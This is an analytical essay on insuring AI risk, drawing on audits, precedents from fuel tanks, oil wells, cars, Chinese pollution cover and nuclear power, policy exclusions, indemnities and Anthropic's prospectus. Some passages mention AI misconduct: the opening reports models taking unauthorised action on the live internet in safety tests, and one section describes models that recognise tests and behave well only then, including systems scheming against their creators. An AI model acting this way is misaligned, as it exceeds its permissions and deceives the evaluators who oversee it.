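Testing dangerous abilities can itself also be risky, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer that demanded more such tests would have to check that the developer could contain them.

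#### Audits and standards

An audit can confirm that a company limits what its AI agents may do, keeps logs and has someone responsible for incidents. AIUC has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC's co-founders Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist argue that small AI companies will adopt whatever safeguards insurers require because they need insurance to win large customers. AIUC stands to gain if this happens.

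A standard makes conditions of cover easier to enforce, since an auditor can check every company against the same list. Setting the right discount is harder, because the insurer would need to know how much less certified companies lose than similar uncertified ones, and that takes years of claims. Until then, certification mainly shows that a company has followed recommended practice. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on what good practice is for AI, beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing.

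AIUC both develops standards and sells insurance. A company in this position has a reason to make its standard strict, because heavy claims would reveal a standard that was too lax. But an easier standard would bring in more customers, especially in the early years before many claims arrive.

#### What developers can hide

A developer knows how it trained a model, which internal tests the model failed and what nearly went wrong. It can show an insurer only the favourable results, and it can change the model after an audit. A deployer may be honest and still unable to give the insurer this information, because it cannot inspect a model it rents.

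Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software flaws. CSIS reports that Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restricted releases left insurers unable to evaluate the most advanced models. Public benchmarks did not help much, because the leading models already scored close to the maximum. Restricting access can therefore make a model less dangerous but harder to insure, unless the developer gives the insurer private access.

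Law can reduce the problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards, and it protects whistleblowers. Schwarcz and Wolff support the Act as an alternative to relying on liability, and Trout supports it as a way to make insurance work better.

#### Models that recognise tests

Even a developer that discloses everything may be unable to supply good measurements if its model behaves differently during tests. Suppose a model causes a serious failure once in every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see only one failure in every 10,000 tests, and an insurer that relied on their results would charge a tenth of the fair premium. Running more of the same tests would make the insurer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

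An insurer could then lower a developer's premium for a model that had only become better at recognising tests. If the next version of the model recognised 99 percent of tests, its measured failure rate would fall to one in 100,000, even if it was no safer in real use. Trout expects AI risk to involve fewer adapting opponents than cyber risk does, but makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators, in which case the system under test is itself an opponent.

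#### Pricing from real use

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies a general test of whether a risk is insurable, and one of the six criteria is whether an insurer can assess the chance and size of a loss. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI by a longer version of the same test. CSIS reports that AI failed the criterion on information asymmetry outright, because companies know much more about their own use of AI than insurers do.

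*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) focuses more on how to set a price. It estimates losses from an AI agent's observable behaviour, the setting in which a company uses it, and the customers the agent could harm. For the software company whose agent maintains clients' databases, this might mean counting how often the agent tries to delete records and how often an employee stops it, and estimating how much the records are worth.

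Records of real use avoid some of the weaknesses of questionnaires and staged tests. With them, an insurer could offer the software company a lower premium if its approval step prevented deletions. But the company would have to share sensitive logs, and the insurer would have to make sure they were complete. The method also works best for common failures. An insurer can learn from a million ordinary tasks how often an agent deletes the wrong file, but those tasks may not include any attempt to make a pathogen.

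## Evidence from nuclear power, fuel tanks, oil wells and cars

An insurer of underground fuel tanks can easily learn most of what it needs to set a price: a tank's age, material and number of walls, and whether the site has leaked before. In 1995 Michigan made its tank owners buy such insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept public funds that charged every owner the same. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states to test whether risk-based premiums prevent accidents.

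### Fuel tanks

Steel tanks corrode underground, and the fuel that escapes can poison drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show they could cover at least $1 million in costs from a leak. Many petrol stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a large leak can cost more than a station will ever earn. To spare owners the price of private insurance, all three states set up funds that paid for clean-ups and for damage to neighbours. Owners paid about $100 per tank per year, whatever the tank's condition, and a fuel tax paid most of the funds' costs.

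By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. In 2004 one large insurer, Zurich, charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997 another insurer refused to cover a typical unprotected steel system from 1975 at any price.

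These differences were large enough to change an owner's decisions. According to Yin and colleagues, a double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved premiums with a present value of about $5,300 over 30 years. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums, and spending the money a year sooner cost roughly $2,700. An owner covered by a state fund would have saved nothing by doing either.

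The table shows yearly leaks per 100 sites, counting sites that had closed.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

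The estimate depends on the method of comparison. Michigan had more leaks to begin with, so its rate had more room to fall. If its rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites each year. By that comparison, private insurance still had a large effect, preventing about 0.94 leaks per 100 sites each year, or roughly 2,000 leaks over the eight years.

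Michigan's stations did not close at a higher rate than those in Illinois, but the ones that closed had leaked more. Their earlier closure explains about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois, and stations that stayed open throughout account for the other half. At those stations, the average number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed the same in Michigan and rose by 31 percent in Illinois. Risk-based premiums seem to have led some owners to take more care and others to close their stations.

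Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because the fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, state officials checked for leaks whenever a tank was removed, and buyers normally tested a site before paying for it.

Only one state switched, and Yin and colleagues call for tests in the nine others that later closed their funds. The study shows that a premium that rewards precautions leads to fewer accidents than a flat fee does. Because every station in the study had cover, it does not show whether insured stations leaked less than uninsured ones would have.

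Uninsured stations might have been careless too. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that fines after a leak do too little because small firms escape them through bankruptcy, and that firms ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk. Their argument suggests that uninsured stations would be careless, but it doesn't measure how careless they were.

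### Cars

Evidence from road accidents comes closer to comparing what happens with and without insurance. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) covers American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory. Cohen and Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose where these laws led more drivers to buy insurance. They also found that deaths rose by about 6 percent under no-fault laws, which send accident victims to their own insurer and limit their right to sue the other driver.

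Many of the drivers most affected by compulsory insurance have few assets. Insurance can still make them less careful, even though they could not have paid for a serious crash anyway. An uninsured driver with $20,000 in savings could lose all of it in a fairly ordinary collision, and a basic policy removes that worry. The premium does little to restore the incentive to drive carefully if it depends mainly on age, address and past accidents, because the insurer cannot see whether the driver slows down in the rain. States did not adopt these laws at random, so other changes on their roads may explain part of the result.

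Car insurers can now monitor how their customers drive. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large American insurer that offered customers possible discounts on later premiums if they let it track their driving for a short time. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted also became about 30 percent safer while the insurer was tracking them.

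The 30 percent improvement is the better evidence of loss prevention, because it is a change in how the same people drove. However, the drivers were volunteers, and those who expected to do badly could decline. The improvement also applies only to the period of tracking. An insurer that wanted careful driving all year would have to keep tracking its customers, or at least keep them unsure of when it was doing so. For AI agents, logs could provide a continuous record of behavior.

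### Pollution insurance in China

Studies of pollution insurance in China have found that it can make firms either more or less careful. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) took advantage of the fact that places adopted environmental liability insurance at different times, and compared changes in firms' behaviour where the policy was in place with changes where it was not. Firms affected by the policy reduced their efforts to treat polluted water. The reduction was smaller where officials supervised firms strictly, which suggests that supervision can limit the moral hazard that insurance creates.

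Shenzhen required electroplating firms and circuit board makers to buy pollution liability insurance. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang compared these firms with other industries in Shenzhen and with firms in a neighbouring city without the requirement. The requirement reduced environmental violations by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72 percent. Only about half of the firms complied, and those that bought insurance committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that did not.

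The two numbers are consistent if firms expected their premiums to depend on past violations. A firm without a policy would then have had a reason to reduce its violations before buying one, and no cover to make it careless. Cassidy and colleagues find some evidence that the extra violations among insured firms came from moral hazard rather than from dirtier firms being more likely to buy insurance. On this reading, the prospect of a risk-based premium produced most of the reduction in violations, and the cover itself reversed part of it. Firms may also have taken the requirement as a sign that officials were about to look at their industry more closely, which would reduce violations even without insurers.

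*Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation* is more favourable. It found that a pilot scheme that began in 2008 promoted the "green transformation" of companies listed on the stock market. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because a company can invest in greener business and still treat less of its waste water, and because listed companies are larger and more closely watched than most.

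The Chinese results differ from one another, which is consistent with the theory that insurance can either increase or reduce harm overall. None of them supports the simple claim that compulsory liability insurance makes firms cleaner.

### Oil wells

Texas tried to stop oil and gas producers from using bankruptcy to avoid paying for harm they caused. Producers are supposed to plug wells they no longer use, because open wells can contaminate groundwater. But a small firm with an old well could take the last of the oil and go out of business, leaving an "orphan" well for the state to plug. Four-fifths of Texas operators had yearly revenue below about $1.05 million.

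A law passed in 2001 required every operator to provide a financial guarantee. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, in a month the state had assigned, so the requirement took effect in stages between March 2002 and February 2003. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this timetable to compare firms just before and after they needed the guarantee. The figures below come from the paper's online appendix, which also uses producers in Louisiana as a check.

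| Outcome | Change in Texas |
|---|---|
| Share of operators leaving the industry | Up 5 to 7 percentage points in the year the rule took effect, from about 10% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest four-fifths of firms | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells left by departing firms, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas), per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% relative to Louisiana |

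The firms that left were mostly small. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 percent left in the first year of the rule, compared with about 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7 percent. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, violations fell at small firms but not at large ones, as one would expect if small firms had been careless because their assets were limited.

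The evidence that firms left is strong, because the departures appear exactly when the rule began and don't appear in Louisiana. The fall in violations and the 69 percent fall in blowouts are less certain, because both rest on comparing Texas with its own past. For both, Boomhower measures the change from June 2001, when the law passed, months before any firm had to comply. Boomhower also reviewed the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in those two years and found them mainly procedural, which makes a rival explanation less likely.

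Most of these guarantees were probably not insurance in the sense that matters here. Under Section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, operators who must file a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit can instead use a prepaid insurance policy for plugging a particular well. With a bond, a company called a surety promises to pay the state if the operator doesn't. If the surety pays, it then tries to recover the money from the operator. *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, an article by the insurance broker AssuredPartners that warns against higher bonds, puts the usual price at 2.5 to 3.5 percent of the bond per year. Sureties also typically ask for collateral worth at least half the bond.

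Suppose an operator must post a $100,000 bond and plugging its wells would cost $80,000. If the operator abandons the wells without plugging them, the surety pays the $80,000 and recovers it from the operator's collateral, so the bond gives the operator no reason to be less careful. A liability policy would pay the $80,000 without requiring repayment, so it would need a deductible or a risk-based premium to preserve the operator's incentive to be careful.

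The Texas results are therefore good evidence that firms behave better when they cannot escape liability through bankruptcy, but weaker evidence about insurance that pays the cost for the firm. Like liability insurers, sureties assessed each firm before agreeing to back it. The price depended on the firm's finances and safety record, and firms that could not afford it had to sell up or close.

If a guarantee is smaller than the cost of the harm it covers, a rich firm can still shed a liability by selling it to a poor one. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a newer working paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks changes in the ownership of American wells. Low-earning wells are especially likely to pass to low-earning firms, and wells that change owners are less likely to be plugged later. An AI developer might do something similar by placing a risky product in a thinly funded subsidiary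 or licensing it to a start-up.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear power, unlike these industries, faces losses on the scale of the $20 billion disaster in the earlier examples, and it has had compulsory liability insurance since the 1950s. When private companies first considered building reactors, insurers together offered $60 million of cover, far less than a bad accident might cost. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised $500 million of public money on top of the private cover. Congress later replaced the public money with a levy on reactor owners.

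Each reactor site must now carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments come to about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for anything more.

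*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), written before Trout worked for an AI insurance company, describes liability for nuclear accidents as strict, exclusive and capped. Strict liability means that victims do not have to prove the operator was careless, and exclusive liability means that they pursue one party instead of a chain of suppliers. American law achieves this indirectly. The operator's insurance policy pays on behalf of whoever is found liable, and operators lose their usual defences only if the regulator declares an accident extraordinary, which it did not do for Three Mile Island in 1979.

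#### What the insurers do

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a joint operation of many insurance companies that share the risk, sells the first layer of cover. It has no competitor in insuring liability to outsiders. Its engineers inspect the plants, and it shares their reports and recommendations with the operators. It also gives each plant an engineering rating that affects the premium.

The operators own a second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that mainly covers damage to their own plants. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. According to Trout, INPO once took warnings that a utility had ignored to the utility's board and to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief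 operating officer lost their jobs.

The liability cover gives operators a weaker financial incentive to be careful than its size suggests. Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to outsiders. ANI pays the first $500 million, and operators pay the other $4.5 billion through a levy of about $47 million per reactor. A company with one reactor pays the same $47 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's, so it bears only about 1 percent of the damage above $500 million that its own carelessness causes. The levy also gives it a strong reason to want other operators to be careful, which may help to explain why the industry accepted an inspection body with real power.

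The first layer gives a plant's operator only a little more reason to take care. The average premium for a site with one reactor has been about $1.3 million a year. If a good engineering rating reduced that by a fifth, the operator would save $260,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so one day's closure would cost the operator more than three times that saving.

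A nuclear operator stands to lose more from damage to its own plant than from liability to others. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million for outsiders' claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost around $1 billion. Even with no liability, an operator would have a strong reason to avoid a meltdown. An AI developer has less of this incentive, because it would still have its model after the model helped someone attack a power grid.

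#### Insurers, the regulator and INPO

American reactors became more reliable and had fewer serious incidents in the decades after Three Mile Island. Insurers may have contributed, but the regulator tightened its rules and the industry founded INPO and NEIL within about two years of the accident. These changes affected every American reactor at about the same time, so there is no comparison group that would separate the effect of insurance from the effects of the other changes.

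Judging by the figures above, the regulator seems to have mattered more than ANI's premiums. It could shut a plant, while ANI's rating could only make the plant slightly more expensive to run. INPO's influence is harder to separate from that of insurers. INPO's own inspectors do the work, but NEIL's rule supports INPO's authority by giving every operator a reason to belong to it. INPO also relied on the regulator in the case of the dismissed executives. Trout lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action among the conditions that made self-regulation work, and insurance provides none of these.

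Trout presents nuclear power as a successful precedent. It clearly is one for the supply of insurance, because operators have been able to buy cover for a frightening and poorly understood risk for almost 70 years. But the evidence that insurers reduced the risk consists mostly of activities, such as inspections and advice, rather than accidents prevented.

#### The insurers' estimate

Supporters of relying on insurers also point to insurers' estimates of nuclear risk. Early on, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). An official study in 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

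American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one such accident in that time would have been about 2.5 percent under the official estimate and about 71 percent under the insurers' estimate, so in 1979 the insurers' estimate looked far more realistic.

The longer record supports the insurers' estimate less well. American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years, and no large power reactor in the country has melted down since 1979. The insurers' rate implies about 12 accidents over those 5,000 reactor-years and the official rate implies a quarter of one, so the single accident that occurred is closer to the official figure. However, safety improved after 1979, and neither estimate was a forecast of reactor safety after operators had learned from an accident. The two estimates may also have counted different kinds of accident.

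The episode shows that insurers did not simply accept official reassurance, which is relevant to the worry that they will underprice AI catastrophes to win business. It does not show that they can measure such risks well, because one accident is not enough to tell which of two estimates was better, even when they differ by a factor of 50, and an insurer that fears a risk has a commercial reason to quote a high number.

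### Which conditions AI shares

The table sets out the conditions in each industry next to what happened to harm.

| Setting | How cover rewarded precaution | Policyholders | Who owes for the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fuel tanks | Lower premiums for newer and better tanks | Owners of thousands of sites, many of them small firms | The tank's owner | Leaks fell by more than under flat fees |
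| Texas oil wells | Prices reflected finances and safety record | Thousands of operators, most of them small | The well's operator | Orphan wells fell sharply; blowouts also fell |
| Shenzhen factories | Firms expected premiums to depend on past violations | Firms in two industries | The polluting firm | Violations fell, but insured firms had more than uninsured ones |
| Compulsory car insurance | Weakly, and mostly after an accident | Millions of drivers | The driver at fault, except under no-fault laws | Deaths rose |
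| Nuclear plants | Engineering ratings and membership of INPO | A few dozen large operators at most | The operator, up to a cap | No comparison group |

Wherever harm measurably fell, premiums or prices depended on the policyholder's conduct, and it was clear who had to pay. These cases did not all involve a small number of large policyholders. The best-measured improvements came from thousands of petrol stations and small oil producers, although nuclear inspections fit Trout's expectation that insurers put more effort into reducing losses when they cover a few big risks.

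Insurers could cover so many small customers in Michigan because the precautions were simple. Engineers already knew that double-walled fibreglass tanks hardly corrode, so insurers only had to ask what kind of tank a station had. The state also had well over 1,000 leaks a year before the switch, enough to show which tanks failed. Nobody knows the effect of any AI developer's safeguards against catastrophic misuse that well. An insurer can ask whether a developer filters dangerous requests, but it can infer much less about the risk from the answer than from the age of a tank.

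Liability is also clearer for a tank or a well, which stays in one place and has a recorded owner, than for an AI system, whose part in a harm may never be discovered. Like nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few and large, so an insurer could afford to inspect each one thoroughly. AI meets this condition better than the others, but this condition also has the least evidence behind it.

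Government enforcement supported the insurers in the successful cases. Michigan officials inspected 30 to 40 percent of tank sites each year and federal law punished owners who hid a leak, whereas cyber insurers worked for years without comparable reporting. The law also required tank owners, oil producers and nuclear operators to have insurance or some other guarantee, so a firm that rejected an insurer's terms still needed some other guarantee. No American agency licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

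Companies that deploy AI may resemble petrol stations more than AI developers do. A company that uses AI agents to answer customers or maintain databases has fairly frequent failures, a contract that defines what it owes, and some precautions that an insurer can check, such as backups and human approval of deletions. The Michigan results give some reason to expect risk-based premiums to reduce those failures. For a stolen or misused frontier model, the closest precedent is the nuclear industry, where nobody has managed to separate the insurers' effect from that of the regulator and the operators.

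## Who carries AI risk when insurers exclude it

Michigan could send its tank owners to private insurers because those insurers would cover most of them. Insurers are warier of AI, and since 2025 several have asked American state regulators for permission to exclude it from ordinary business policies. Regulators have approved more than 80 percent of these requests, according to CSIS. When an exclusion applies, the loss stays with whichever firm the law holds responsible, unless a contract passes it to another firm. If neither firm can pay, the victim bears the loss.

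### What the law makes firms pay for

American claims over AI rest mostly on state law that long predates AI. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer or deployer was careless and that this caused the harm. Product liability is strict for some defects, but when the defect is in the design, courts in many states consider whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. Courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed in a case brought by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide.

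Some of the losses that people fear most from AI are hard to recover. A victim who loses money but suffers no injury or property damage usually cannot sue a stranger for negligence. If a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, and this argument is stronger when the crime was hard to foresee. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from using a related defence, that the AI acted autonomously.

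The deployer is often the first to face a claim because the victim dealt with it directly. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, must obey the same discrimination law as one that uses a manager. Some companies, such as Google, are both developer and deployer. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes a suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer. Wolf River says that an AI summary in Google's search results falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. It blames such errors for $24 million of lost sales in 2024 and wants $110 million in damages.

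The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely to be right.

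Several firms can owe damages for the same harm. A model's developer can be liable as the maker of a component, and a deployer that sells a product under its own name can be liable as the manufacturer. A criminal's involvement does not reduce what these firms owe if a defect also contributed. If a hacker used a security flaw to take over a household robot and injured someone with it, the manufacturer could owe the full damages.

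Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover data they use for work or property they use only for work. If an AI agent deleted a business's records, the business would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems, but later withdrew it. Riedenstein reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal.

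### Passing the loss on by contract

An indemnity is a promise to pay for another party's losses from a particular kind of claim. It divides the loss between the firms that sign it and normally does not affect the victim's rights. The European directive does not allow any contract to take those rights away.

Suppose a software company pays a developer $200,000 a year for an AI model, and a fault in the model leads the company's AI agent to delete a client's records. The client claims $2 million. Contracts for business software often cap what the seller owes at about a year's fees. With such a cap, the developer pays at most $200,000 and the software company bears at least $1.8 million. If the developer had given an uncapped indemnity for this kind of claim, it would bear the full $2 million.

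The best-known AI indemnities cover copyright claims. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend business customers sued by copyright owners over a model's output. The developer is well placed to bear this loss because it chose the training data, which its customers cannot inspect. But the indemnity works like insurance for customers and can make them careless, so Microsoft's promise applies only to those who use the filters built into its products.

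Terms for the general public, by contrast, tend to shift losses to users. The monitoring site ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Anthropic's users agree to cover the company's losses from claims, and it has found similar clauses on 233 platforms. These clauses offer a developer little protection against a large loss, because few users could pay for one.

Liability insurers commonly refuse to pay for obligations that a policyholder took on only by contract. A developer that gives its customers an uncapped indemnity may therefore have to bear losses that its own insurer will not cover.

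### What ordinary policies cover

Most business policies define cover by the kind of harm, so a general liability policy that does not mention AI will normally pay for an injury that AI causes as it would for one that a forklift causes. People in the trade call this silent cover. It tends to favour the policyholder, since courts usually resolve unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it.

Many American insurers use standard wording from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three ISO exclusions for generative AI:

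- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a company's products and finished work.

The table shows how the widest of the three, CG 40 47, would affect some typical losses.

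| Loss | Policy that would normally respond | Does CG 40 47 remove the cover? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's AI translation leaves a warning off a cleaning product, and a customer is burned | General liability | Yes |
| A retailer's chatbot tells customers that a rival is a fraud | General liability | Yes |
| A software company's agent deletes a client's records | Technology errors and omissions | No |
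| An AI screening tool unlawfully rejects older applicants | Employment practices liability | No |
| An attacker steals customer data through a company's AI agent | Cyber | No |

Many of the most common AI failures therefore fall under policies that this form does not change. Individual insurers can go further, as W.R. Berkley did when it proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, says this exclusion would extend to products that merely incorporate AI. Since so much office software now contains AI, an insurer could use that wording to dispute claims that have little to do with it.

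Such a broad exclusion could also discourage insured companies from keeping detailed logs of what their AI agents do. An insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies, and those logs might supply the proof. Yet insurers would need the same logs to set a risk-based premium.

The approval rate of more than 80 percent probably overstates how much cover has already disappeared, because an insurer with permission to use an exclusion does not have to use it. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed, thinks the growing number of filings means insurers will soon adopt the exclusions.

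Some insurers are instead selling dedicated AI cover. AllMind, an investment-research company, lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Trout's employer), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the sellers. A policy written for AI avoids disputes over whether a policy that doesn't mention AI covers it, and gives the insurer a reason to ask what precautions a company takes. But it pays only up to its limit. A policy with a $10 million limit would pay the whole claim for the deleted records, but only 0.05 percent of the losses from a $20 billion disaster.

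### What Anthropic told investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes reports a broader warning that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. More capital would solve only the capacity problem, because a well-funded insurer may still refuse a risk it cannot assess.

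Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls these documents mostly repetitive boilerplate but thinks Anthropic played down the danger of its technology.

The copyright settlement is firmer evidence because the loss has already happened. Brittain (2026) reports in *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* that a federal judge in San Francisco approved it in July. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole amount. The shortfall may have had causes other than insurers' fear of AI. The writers who sued accused Anthropic of downloading pirated copies of their books, and insurers often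 resist paying for deliberate copying by any company. The settlement may also have exceeded an ordinary policy limit.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities. These are more dangerous when more customers could claim at once. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 of revenue in the year to September 2026. If all of them had an uncapped indemnity, and copyright owners sued 1 percent of them for $10 million each over the same flaw in a model, Anthropic would owe about $1.2 billion. That is nearly as much as the settlement, although no single claim would be unusually large.

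Anthropic can bear losses on that scale. Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion, which would pay for a $20 billion disaster even without the planned share sale. Its shareholders would therefore bear most of an uninsured loss of a few billion dollars. If a much larger loss exceeded what Anthropic could pay, its customers and the public would bear the rest.

### Does the loss of cover slow adoption?

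In his CSIS paper, Gregory Allen argues that the retreat of insurers threatens to slow innovation and the adoption of AI. He describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". A company that loses cover must bear the whole risk itself or avoid AI, and it gets no advice on using it more safely. Allen wants the government to help create a market in which insurance speeds up adoption.

Losing cover discourages some companies more than others, depending on their size and what else they can do about the risk. Suppose the owner of the software company has $3 million in total and the logarithmic utility used in earlier examples. The company's AI service has a 10 percent chance each year of leading to a $2 million claim. Backups that cost $80,000 a year would reduce the claim to $500,000. The table shows how much the service must earn each year, before these costs, to be worth running.

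| | With full cover at a fair premium | Without cover |
|---|---|---|
| Without backups | $200,000 | $294,000 |
| With backups | $130,000 | $134,000 |

Without backups, losing insurance rules out any service that earns between $200,000 and $294,000, even though such a service earns more than its expected harm. With backups, that $94,000 gap shrinks to $4,000. The owner can do almost as well without insurance because backups prevent most of the loss it would have covered.

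Allen's argument is therefore strongest for small companies whose losses nobody can cheaply limit. For example, a company can't undo an injury caused by bad medical advice the way it can restore a deleted record from a backup. A large company that is indifferent to risk would run the service whenever the service earned more than the expected loss, with or without insurance. But it might still refuse to buy the service from a small, uninsured supplier.

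Riedenstein reports a similar worry from Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament. Small European companies mostly buy AI from others, and he worries they may give it up if cover becomes very expensive or unavailable. Riedenstein also notes that companies rushed to adopt AI even though people had complained about its errors since at least 2022. Many of them may have assumed that their existing policies would pay, so that rush doesn't reliably predict what they will do once those policies explicitly exclude AI.

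### What withdrawal does to precaution

The software company could also prevent deletions by having an employee approve each one. Suppose this would cut the yearly chance of the $2 million claim from 10 to 4 percent. The table shows the most the company would pay each year for either precaution alone.

| Situation | Backups (loss reduction) | Approval (loss prevention) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | $0 |
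| Full cover, fair risk-based premium | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| No cover, owner with $3 million | $257,000 | $176,000 |
| No cover, large risk-neutral company | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| No cover, risk-neutral company with only $400,000 | $0 | About $25,000 |

When an insurer withdraws cover, backups are worth at least as much as before to any company that can pay the claim itself. They are worth more if the premium was flat, or if it was risk-based and the owner dislikes risk. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and measures that reduce the size of a loss are substitutes, so losing the insurance can make backups more valuable. The end of moral hazard adds to this effect, because the company no longer has an insurer to pay for its losses.

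Losing cover can make an owner value prevention more or less. In the table, the owner with $3 million values approval more highly after losing cover. Suppose instead that the claim is very likely, and approval cuts its yearly chance from 60 to 54 percent. Approval is still worth $120,000 to the owner with a risk-based premium, but without cover the owner would pay only about $91,000 for it, like the uninsured firm in the earlier example of a likely loss. Withdrawal would lower prevention here, but only because the insurer had been rewarding it with a lower premium.

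An insurer that provides silent cover usually does not lower its premium when a company takes a precaution such as adding an approval step, because the insurer never asked about AI. For a company that can pay its claims, silent cover therefore has the same effect as the flat premium in the first row, and an exclusion should increase both kinds of precaution.

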